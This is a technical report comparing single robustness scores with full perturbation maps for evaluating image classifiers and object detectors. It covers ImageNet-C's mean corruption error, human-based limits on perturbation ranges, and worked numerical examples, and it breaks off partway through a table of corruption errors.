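# Single robustness scores and full perturbation maps in the evaluation of computer vision models

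## Robustness scores and robustness maps defined

A computer vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network trained on labelled pictures, that takes in an image and outputs a description of what it contains. Its accuracy drops when images are blurred, dark, noisy or tilted, sometimes at levels that hardly bother a human viewer. Robustness is the degree to which the model maintains its performance under such changes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) takes a definition of this kind from a 2022 draft ISO standard on the quality of AI systems. The survey notes that the drafters had replaced the older word "ability" with "degree", which makes robustness a quantity that has to be measured.

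An evaluator can report the measurements as a robustness score or a robustness map. A robustness score is a single number computed from results under many conditions. A robustness map shows how performance varies with the conditions, as a curve, a heat map or a higher-dimensional table. Scores make it easy to rank fifty models, but a rank may not help someone decide whether to let a particular model steer a vehicle at dusk in the rain.

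### What the models put out

An image classifier gives a whole image a probability for each class in a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest probability. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) used two standard accuracy measures. Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the right class ranks first, while top-5 accuracy accepts the right class anywhere in the first five, because a photograph labelled with one object often contains others. In one of their examples, a network correctly labelled a photograph "Persian cat" but changed the label to "toy poodle" after a small amount of Gaussian blur was added.

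An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, misname one or put the box in the wrong place. Evaluators measure the overlap between a predicted box and the true one as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if the overlap passes a threshold. Average precision then combines missed objects and false alarms, across all confidence cut-offs, into one figure. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) follows the conventions of its datasets, using a 50% overlap threshold for one and an average over thresholds from 50% to 95% for the others. It also shows a standard detector missing an object in a picture with added snow, although a person could still see the object plainly.

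### Perturbations, common and adversarial

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input image that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A stop sign rotated by ten degrees is still a stop sign, so a model can be tested on the rotated image without anyone labeling it again. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) therefore treats robustness tests as a case of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method in which the tester knows how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. Some changes do alter the correct answer, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down, which makes it a 9.

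A perturbation parameter is a number that sets how a perturbation is applied, such as the angle of a rotation or the width of a blur. Many benchmarks offer only a few preset strengths, called severity levels and often numbered 1 to 5. The perturbation space is the set of all combinations of parameter values that the evaluator considers. A test point is one combination at which the evaluator runs the model on a set of images.

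Real images degrade at several points between the scene and the model. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) distinguish degradation caused by the environment (fog, rain), the sensor and optics (noise, defocus), the camera's processing and compression, and later data transfer. They argue that the origin matters even when the result looks the same, because a detector that withstands artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on motion blur.

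Degradations like these are common corruptions. They arise without regard to the model. An adversarial perturbation is different in kind, because an attacker, or a tester playing one, searches for the small change that makes this particular model go wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and corruptions $c$ that occur with roughly their real-world frequency, corruption robustness is an average:

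$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all additive changes $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\;P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Read literally, the second formula uses the single $\delta$ that does the most damage across all images. Attacks usually use a separate $\delta$ for each image, which is a harsher test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-image version and defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size.

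Whether an evaluator should worry about adversarial or non-adversarial perturbations depends on whether anyone has a motive to attack the model. Dodge and Karam thought that carefully chosen noise was unlikely to occur in practice, and that blur and sensor noise were much more likely. Wang and colleagues discuss a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that separates the two kinds of robustness. They interpret adversarial robustness as a security concern and non-adversarial robustness as a safety concern.

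### The function behind both forms of report

Write $\theta$ for a parameter setting, for example "blur width 2, brightness reduced by half", and $T_\theta(x)$ for the image $x$ perturbed at that setting. With $n$ test images and their correct labels,

$$r(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_\theta(x_j))=y_j\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. So $r(\theta)$ is the share of test images that the model handles correctly at setting $\theta$. Arif and colleagues define the result of a single robustness test in just this way, with severity levels for $\theta$. For a detector, the evaluator puts average precision at $\theta$ in place of the share.

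A robustness map displays $r(\theta)$ over the perturbation space. On a gridded map, each test point is one cell. A failure region is a part of the space where $r(\theta)$ falls below a stated requirement. A robustness score is any single number the evaluator computes from the values $r(\theta_1),\dots,r(\theta_N)$.

Plotting accuracy against perturbation strength is somewhat older than the standard robustness score. In 2016, Dodge and Karam tested four networks at nine widths of blur and ten strengths of noise, and found average accuracy below 20% at a noise level where people could still recognise the objects easily. Later that year, in *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer used a method from psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on controlled stimuli. They plotted accuracy against the amount of perturbation to find the level at which a model begins to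 fail, and explicitly contrasted this with the summary statistics of ordinary benchmarks. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered objects in different poses and found that classifiers got 97% of the pose space wrong for objects they readily recognised in the usual position. Hamdi and Ghanem drew two-dimensional maps over camera angles in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The score took its standard form in 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruption types at five severity levels and a single summary score, the mean corruption error (mCE). Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 types to object detectors within the year.

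### Five ways to get from a map to a number

The plain mean is the commonest:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\theta_i)$$

Arif and colleagues call the single score aggregate robustness. Every test point counts equally, so the score depends on which points the evaluator includes. For example, adding ten settings of mild blur will raise the score of a model that performs well under mild blur.

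An exposure-weighted mean replaces the equal weights with the exposure distribution, that is, with how often each combination of conditions occurs in the intended use:

$$R_{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,r(\theta_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i=1$$

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, express the same sum in terms of errors. They divide the input space into small cells, multiply the failure rate in each cell by the probability that the next input falls there, and add the results. The total estimates the probability that the model misclassifies its next input in service, which a safety engineer can use if the cell probabilities are right. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition also includes real-world frequencies, although their mCE weights all 15 corruption types equally.

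The minimum is the worst-cell accuracy, the lowest average accuracy at any single test point:

$$R_{\min}=\min_{i}\; r(\theta_i)$$

One freak cell decides it. A quantile is the usual compromise. For a tolerance $\rho$, the evaluator reports the highest level that the model reaches in at least a share $1-\rho$ of the cells:

$$Q_{\rho}=\max\Big\{u:\ \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: r(\theta_i)\ge u\}\ \ge\ 1-\rho\Big\}$$

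In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) developed a related idea for individual images. They require a classifier to withstand all but a small fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations of each image. They argue that a few rare perturbations account for much of what is lost by requiring it to withstand all of them. Rare failures may still matter in a safety case.

Finally, the evaluator can fix a requirement $\tau$ and report the share of the space where the model meets it:

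$$S_{\tau}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: r(\theta_i)\ge\tau\}$$

Hamdi and Ghanem computed the average size of the regions of camera angles in which a network reliably recognises an object, as a fraction of all the angles considered. InceptionV3 had a slightly lower error than ResNet50 on ordinary ImageNet images (22.6% against 23.9%), but its regions were on average less than half as large (7.92% of the angles against 16.79%).

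### Two models with the same mean

Suppose an evaluator tests two classifiers, A and B, on a 3 by 3 grid of blur and darkness levels. Each cell gives invented values of $r(\theta)$, first for model A and then for model B.

| | No blur | Mild blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 |
| Dim | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 |
| Very dark | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.85 / **0.21** |

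Model A's mean is 0.85. Model B's is $(8\times0.93+0.21)/9=7.65/9$, which is also 0.85.

An evaluator who sees only the two means cannot tell that model B fails where strong blur and deep darkness coincide. The evaluator also cannot tell that this failure comes from an interaction, an effect of two perturbations together that their separate effects do not predict. Neither strong blur alone nor darkness alone lowers model B's accuracy. Adding accuracy on clean images would, if anything, make the report more misleading, because most people would pick model B if the means were equal and it scored 0.93 on clean images against 0.85 for the other model.

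The other reductions do separate the models, but they do not agree on which is better.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.10$ | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.20$ | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Share of cells at 0.80 or above | 9/9 | 8/9 |
| Share of cells at 0.90 or above | 0/9 | 8/9 |

The bad cell is one ninth of the grid, about 11%, so a tolerance of 10% counts it and a tolerance of 20% ignores it. Similarly, model A looks perfect against a requirement of 0.80 and useless against 0.90. An exposure-weighted mean would favour one model or the other depending on how often dark, blurred images occur in use.

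A mean over nine cells can come from a very large number of different maps, because fixing the mean leaves eight cells free to vary, as long as all nine stay between 0 and 1. The mean sets only a weak lower bound on the worst cell. If the average over $N$ cells is $R$, the worst cell can be as low as $NR-(N-1)$, or zero if that is negative. With nine cells, the mean has to exceed 8/9, about 0.889, to rule out a score of zero in any cell. With the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, an unweighted mean accuracy would have to exceed about 0.987.

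Real maps are often more regular than model B's. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) plots the precision of four current detectors against corruption severity, and all four curves decline steadily with similar shapes. When every model's curve has the same shape, summarizing each one with a single number, such as the mean, loses little information. But the shapes do not always match. Scionis and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the size of adversarial perturbations and found that the curves of different models cross, so the models' ranking depends on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, 17 defended models moved by at least five places in the ranking under one measure of size.

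### Averaging over images and averaging over cells

A mean score involves two averages. Averaging over the images within a cell gives $r(\theta)$, and averaging those values over cells gives the score. People tend to conflate the two averages, although they fail in different ways.

Using more images makes the estimate in each cell more precise. With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 0.85, the standard error of $r(\theta)$ is about 0.011, and with 10,000 images it is under 0.004. To find untested settings where the model performs badly, the evaluator has to add cells, however many images each cell uses.

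The order of the two averages does not matter as long as both are means. Computing how often the model classifies each image correctly under a randomly drawn perturbation, then averaging over images, gives the same result as before. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines a similar quantity for each image, the probability that the prediction stays the same. The order does matter when a minimum replaces one of the means. Worst-cell accuracy averages over images first and then takes the worst cell. Worst-case accuracy takes the worst cell for each image separately, so it counts only the images that the model classifies correctly at every test point in a stated set.

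Model A's worst-case accuracy could be as high as 0.85 or as low as zero with the same map. On 1,000 images, the model makes 150 errors in each of nine cells, or 1,350 in total. If the same 150 images fail in every cell, the other 850 are always classified correctly and worst-case accuracy is 0.85. If the errors fall on different images in different cells, 1,350 are enough for every image to fail at least once, and worst-case accuracy can be zero. The map is flat in both cases because it records how many images fail in each cell, but not which ones.

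In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine what an evaluator gains by linking each image's clean and perturbed predictions. They sort the pairs into five states: correct both times, newly wrong, newly right, wrong twice with the same answer, and wrong twice with different answers. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the numbers of newly right and newly wrong images. Model B scores 0.93 both without blur and with mild blur, which could mean that no predictions changed, or that out of 1,000 images, 70 became wrong while 70 others became right. A correct prediction's confidence can also fall below the threshold a system requires before acting on it, and accuracy does not reflect this loss.

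Image-level records can also help predict which images a classifier will get wrong. Wei and colleagues ranked images by the probability a classifier gave the correct class under synthetic corruption, then tested the ranking on mildly degraded photographs of the same images shown on a screen. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the riskiest fifth of the images accounted for 67% of the failures, compared with 58% when images were ranked by confidence on the clean versions. The gain was similar on photographs of printed copies, a harder problem, where the figures were 45% and 36%.

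## Choosing the perturbations, their ranges and the test points

A robustness map covers only the perturbation space that the evaluator defines, and a robustness score averages over the same space. If the evaluator leaves out fog, neither will reflect the model's failures in fog. To define the space, the evaluator decides which perturbations to include, what each parameter measures, where its range ends and how closely to space the test points.

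### Perturbations that the intended use produces

A natural place to start when choosing perturbations is the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is specified to operate. Wang and colleagues discuss a draft ISO standard that similarly treats a neural network's domain as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. The evaluator then has to turn attributes like "rain" or "low sun" into changes to an image, and can easily miss some attributes, especially when starting from the filters a software library offers.

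Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used CV-HAZOP, a hazard checklist with 1,470 entries, to choose perturbations more systematically. Each entry names a place in the vision process (such as the light source, the object or the camera), a property of it, and a way that property can go wrong. Hu and colleagues dropped the entries that a single altered image cannot represent, such as changes over time, and kept 954. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus.

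They then went through 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, an image-processing library. Of these, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those had a continuous range. Several transformations often matched the same entry, so they picked one per entry, which left eight. Eight is a small part of the 954 entries, even if many of them overlap, so the evaluator can also use the checklist to see what the available transformations leave untested.

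### What a parameter stands for

A perturbation parameter is most useful if it corresponds to something an operator can measure, such as degrees of rotation. The setting of a fog filter does so only if somebody has worked out which visibility in metres it imitates. An operator can act on a failure region that begins at a visibility of 80 metres, but not on one that begins at "fog 3.5".

Camera settings are already physical quantities. ISO is the sensor's sensitivity to light, and raising it brightens the picture but may add noise. A slower shutter also brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. Each setting therefore changes several image properties at once, whereas a synthetic filter usually changes one.

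Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, varied the settings of a real camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a darkened room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off. The test half of their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 27 manual settings: ISO 250, 2000 or 16000, a shutter time of 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1000 of a second, and an aperture of f/5, f/9 or f/16. Between the extremes, the aperture changes the light by a factor of about 10, the shutter time changes it by 250, and the ISO changes its amplification by 64. Together, the settings span a factor of roughly 160,000 in brightness, and some photographs lose the features that would identify the object.

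ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got 86.3% of the original pictures right and averaged 50.2% over all the manual settings. With the lamps on, its accuracy was 79.0% at the best settings and 4.5% at the worst, so the mean depends heavily on how many extreme settings the grid includes. The mean is also a poor guide to accuracy in a product whose camera always sets its own exposure, because ResNet-50 got only 32.2% of the automatically exposed photographs right.

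Baek and colleagues also found that gains on digitally altered images may not carry over to real photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with simple digital alterations to its training images, then with more aggressive ones added. Adding the aggressive alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Fine-tuning on real photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES, without the digital alterations, gave 55.8% on ImageNet-ES.

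By contrast, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) concluded that synthetic corruptions were a reliable substitute for real ones. It compared models that label every pixel of a street scene, and found that their mean performance on synthetic corruptions at severity 3 correlated very strongly with their performance on real driving images from adverse conditions. This supports using synthetic corruptions to rank models. However, a correlation across models does not establish that a given fog filter setting matches a given density of fog, which a map with physical units needs. The correlation may also weaken once developers train against the synthetic filters, as in the ImageNet-ES experiment.

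The studio setup is limited because its screen gives off light, unlike most objects, and its still pictures cannot show the motion blur that a slow shutter would cause on a road. ImageNet-ES Diverse, a follow-up dataset in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), addresses the first problem with 192,000 photographs of objects that emit no light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting with the same 27 camera settings.

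### Where the range ends

Extending or shortening the range of a perturbation changes a model's mean score even though the model is the same. Here are invented accuracies for two classifiers at nine blur widths.

| Blur width (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Model D | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

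The means depend on where the evaluator stops.

| Widths included | Mean, model C | Mean, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.596 | 0.672 |

Model C has the best single score if the range of widths stops at 4 pixels, but not if it extends to 6. On a map, widening the range adds cells without changing the existing ones, so a reader who only cares about widths up to 4 pixels can ignore the rest.

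Suppose that nobody can tell what the pictures show beyond a width of 6. The evaluator copied the correct labels from the clean images, so $r(\theta)$ still counts a wrong guess at width 8 as an error, even though the label no longer describes what is in the image. The test has lost its label validity, and we learn little about the model from failures there. A system may still receive such images in service, but it should then detect that they are unreadable and slow down or hand over to a person, which the evaluator has to test separately.

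One way to find the limit is to ask people. Hu and colleagues first needed a measure of visible change that worked for different transformations. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the information a person could extract from the original image survives in the altered one. It equals 1 for an unchanged image and falls towards 0 as the information disappears. Leaving aside a special case for invisible changes, their measure is

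$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

For each of their eight transformations, they altered 1,000 images, showed each image to five people for 200 milliseconds, and asked whether it contained a car. They sorted the answers by $\Delta_v$ and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy dropped below its level on the originals. They require that a model's accuracy not drop before that threshold either. A second threshold marks where people begin to change their answers, and an evaluator can check a model against it without knowing the correct labels.

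On ImageNet pictures, the accuracy thresholds ranged from 0.48 for colour jitter (random shifts in colour) to 0.98 for defocus blur, with frost at 0.84. They differ because $\Delta_v$ does not fully capture how hard an image is for people, so an evaluator needs human data for each kind of perturbation. The thresholds also depend on the images. For JPEG compression, the threshold was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

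The perturbations in ImageNet-C exceed the human limits for brightness but fall short of them for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. On CIFAR-10 with JPEG compression, the model that ranked first of seven on the preset benchmark came fifth on the human-based accuracy requirement.

None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but at least one missed narrowly. ResNet-50 fell short of the accuracy requirement for Gaussian noise by 0.45 percentage points, less than the estimate's standard deviation of 0.61 points.

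Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used human accuracy as the scale. People sorted images into 16 categories under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. For each combination, the study measured how far their accuracy (on a logit scale) fell below its mean on undistorted images, in units of the standard deviation on undistorted images. Accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted level in 58 of the 65 conditions and was better than guessing in 54. The 11 conditions where it was not better than guessing formed a separate "extreme" group, with little or no recognisable information.

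The range could end where people start to do worse, which would exclude 58 of these conditions, or where they can only guess, which would exclude 11. The choice therefore affects 47 conditions. The earlier limit suits a requirement that no model should fail where a person would have no trouble, while the later one suits a map meant to show how performance declines. These counts are rough because each condition had only four participants.

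Neither limit marks the point at which a model can no longer use the image. Baek and colleagues found that some of the camera settings with the best model accuracy produced washed-out photographs that people struggled to interpret, while some of the worst settings produced photographs that people found easier to interpret.

### A limit computed from training images

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), looked for a limit without running human experiments. They call a perturbation safe if the image's original label is still correct afterwards, and unsafe otherwise. Adversarial testing usually measures the size of the pixel changes, but this does not separate safe from unsafe perturbations, because heavy noise can change pixels as much as replacing the image with a picture of something else. Their Projected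 Displacement threat instead measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards images of other classes.

Treat an image $x$ as a long list of pixel values, so that a perturbation $\delta$ is a vector added to it. For a training image $\tilde{x}$ of another class, let $u$ be the vector of length one that points from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. The threat is

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|}$$

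where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the distance that $\delta$ moves the image in the direction of $\tilde{x}$. Muthukumar and colleagues used 50 representative images from each other class and set $\beta$ to 1/2, so a threat of 1 means going halfway to an image of another class. If the only such image lies 10 units away, a perturbation of length 6 pointing straight at it has a threat of 6/5, or 1.2. At an angle of 60 degrees the threat is 0.6, and at a right angle it is zero.

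Tests of the measure covered 30 styles of corruption at five severity levels. A threshold of 1 included most of the corruptions and excluded the typical change from one class to another. No threshold on the largest pixel change did both. The measure performed about as well as DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity.

Muthukumar and colleagues admit that a single threshold is coarse. For their picture of a rose hip, the threat was 0.82 for noise and 3.16 for a change to another class, but 1.30 for motion blur, although the label was still correct. An evaluator using a threshold of 1 would discard this valid test image. The definition also assumes that every image has a correct label and has no separate category for images that show nothing recognisable. Human experiments detect such images directly, so the computed threat seems better suited to screening a long list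 of perturbations before human tests.

Muthukumar and colleagues also applied the idea to adversarial testing. When they restricted a standard attack to perturbations with a low threat, the measured robust accuracy of all six models rose, even though, as with models C and D, only the set of permitted perturbations had changed. XCiT-L12 went from 4% to 17%, and from last place to fifth.

### Preset levels and continuous sampling

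Preset levels like the five in ImageNet-C take little effort to use, and everyone who uses them tests on the same images. But the same level can be harder for one type of corruption than for another. Muthukumar and colleagues found that weather corruptions at severity 5 were harder than noise at severity 5. Testing at only five levels also leaves the severities between them unmeasured.

A parameter value is also a poor measure of visible change, as Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. The same increase in brightness can reveal the objects in a dark photograph and wash out those in a bright one. A test point at a single setting therefore mixes images that are still easy with images that are nearly ruined.

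Their solution is to sample parameter values continuously and then organise the results by visible change. They pick an image and a parameter value at random, with every value in the range equally likely, apply the corruption and compute $\Delta_v$. After 50,000 draws they group the images by $\Delta_v$, calculate the accuracy in each group and fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ that never rises. The score is the area under the curve:

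$$R_a=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

In this report's terms, $s(v)$ is a one-dimensional robustness map and $R_a$ is its mean, with every degree of visible change weighted equally. The same procedure gives a second curve for consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same after corruption.

To compare the coverage of the two methods, Shen and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 bands and counted a band as covered if it held at least 20 images.

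| Corruption | Bands covered, ImageNet-C | Bands covered, continuous sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |

Gaps in the range of visible change covered by ImageNet-C affected the comparison of models. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a visible change below 0.5. Two versions of NoisyMix had nearly the same accuracy on the preset images, but the newer one was more accurate over the full range. The ranking of another pair of models reversed between the preset images and the full range.

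Shen and colleagues then measured human performance over the same range. They recruited 7,718 participants online and tested 14 transformations: four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, brightness, frost and two changes of colour. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals, enough to plot a human curve $s_h$ next to each model's curve $s_m$.

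Two measures summarise the comparison. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) subtracts the area by which people lead, as a share of the area under the human curve. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the area by which the model leads, as a share of the area under its own curve:

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,s_h-s_m)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h\,dv},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,s_m-s_h)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_m\,dv}$$

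An HMRI of 1 means that the model does at least as well as people across the whole perturbation range, and an MRSI above 0 means that it does better than people in some part of that range. Because the two scores are separate, better performance at one end of the range can't cancel out worse performance at the other.

None of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, although three did for consistency. The same three were more accurate than people once visible change passed 0.85, which is more evidence that the limits of human vision don't limit what a machine can extract. Blur left the largest gap between models and people. Under uniform noise, the larger of two related models had a higher HMRI but a lower MRSI than the smaller one. This difference comes from the shape of their curves. The larger model was more accurate up to a visible change of about 0.8, then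 dropped well below the smaller one.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 continuously corrupted images. For a standard ResNet-50 under glass blur, $R_a$ rose from 0.468 to 0.647 and HMRI from 0.569 to 0.770. They take this as a sign that testing at preset corruption levels had concealed room for improvement. This is weak evidence, because training on the kind of image a test uses will raise the score on almost any test.

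People responded in much the same way to all four kinds of noise, and to five of the six kinds of blur. An evaluator on a limited budget can therefore collect human data for one kind in each group and use it for the others. Models still need to be tested on each kind, since most were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian noise.

The method works only for changes to pixels, because VIF is not suited to geometric changes. For rotation or viewpoint, the range has to come from the physical situation, such as the roll angles an aircraft can have on approach.

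Continuous sampling still requires choosing a scale. Its coverage for shot noise was only 59%, because noise grows exponentially with the parameter and evenly spread values rarely produce mild noise. The spacing of test points also changes a plain mean, even when the ends of the range stay fixed. Model C's mean was 0.596 over all nine blur widths, but 0.702 over widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

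For a map, the best spacing of test points depends on where performance changes. Model C's accuracy falls by only 0.01 between widths of 0 and 1 pixels but by 0.18 between 4 and 5, so extra test points are more useful in the second interval. If the requirement is an accuracy of 0.80, extra points are most useful between 3 pixels, where model C scores 0.82, and 4 pixels, where it scores 0.70. Testing at 3.25, 3.5 and 3.75 pixels would locate the width at which accuracy drops below 0.80 to within a quarter of a pixel, provided that accuracy falls steadily in between.

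## Averaging the results into one score

Running the model at each chosen test point produces a table of accuracies, which evaluators usually then average. Averaging them into the ImageNet-C score, mean corruption error (mCE), involves more decisions than taking a simple mean.

### From 75 error rates to one number

Of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, three are noise, four are blur, four are weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of ImageNet validation images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. For each type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

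$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

This is the corruption error. Averaging it over the 15 types gives the score:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}$$

Both are percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Multiplying a model's corruption error by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption gives the model's actual error rate. AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of foggy images on average, so a model with a corruption error of 78 in fog misclassifies 0.78 × 81.9%, or about 64%, of them.

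Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others, and they remark that "any baseline will do". That is true for putting the corruptions on a similar scale, but the choice of baseline can still affect how models rank. Suppose model P gets 60% of images wrong under impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and 40% wrong under changed brightness, while model Q gets 66% and 35% wrong. P has the lower plain average, 50.0% against 50.5%. AlexNet's errors are 92.3% for impulse noise and 56.5% for brightness. Dividing by these puts Q ahead, with an average of 66.7 against 67.9.

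The division therefore gives some corruptions more weight than others. One percentage point of error under changed brightness affects a model's score as much as 1.6 points under impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors under changed brightness. There is no obvious reason for a safety engineer to want this weighting.

Weighting the 15 types equally is a second value judgement. Noise gets a fifth of the total weight because the benchmark has three kinds of it, while fog gets a fifteenth. Weighting the five severities equally is a third value judgement, and the resulting average doesn't show at which severities the errors occur, much as the mean didn't show model B's failure on very dark, blurred images.

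### Subtracting the clean error

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate to begin with. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

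The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. It measures how much accuracy a model loses, and it can rank models differently from mCE. ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7 against 84.7), but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). From results like these, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy.

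That conclusion depends on relative mCE, which has some odd properties. A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 percentage points, its whole clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. A model that gets every image wrong, clean or corrupted, loses nothing and so has a perfect relative mCE of zero.

The denominators are also small for mild corruptions. AlexNet loses only 17.2 points under JPEG compression, compared with 48.8 under impulse noise, so a given loss counts almost three times as much under JPEG as under impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative error of 229 for JPEG. JPEG compression alone accounts for nearly half of the gap between SqueezeNet's relative mCE of 117.9 and AlexNet's 100.

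### ResNet-18 against VGG-19

Two networks from the original results show how individual scores combine into the average. Both are now outdated, but Hendrycks and Dietterich published every column for them, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | CE, VGG-19 | CE, ResNet-18 | VGG-19 minus ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 89 | 87 | 2 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 91 | 88 | 3 |
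| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 95 | 91 | 4 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 98 | 91 | 7 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 89 | 86 | 3 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 86 | 84 | 2 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 68 | 69 | −1 |
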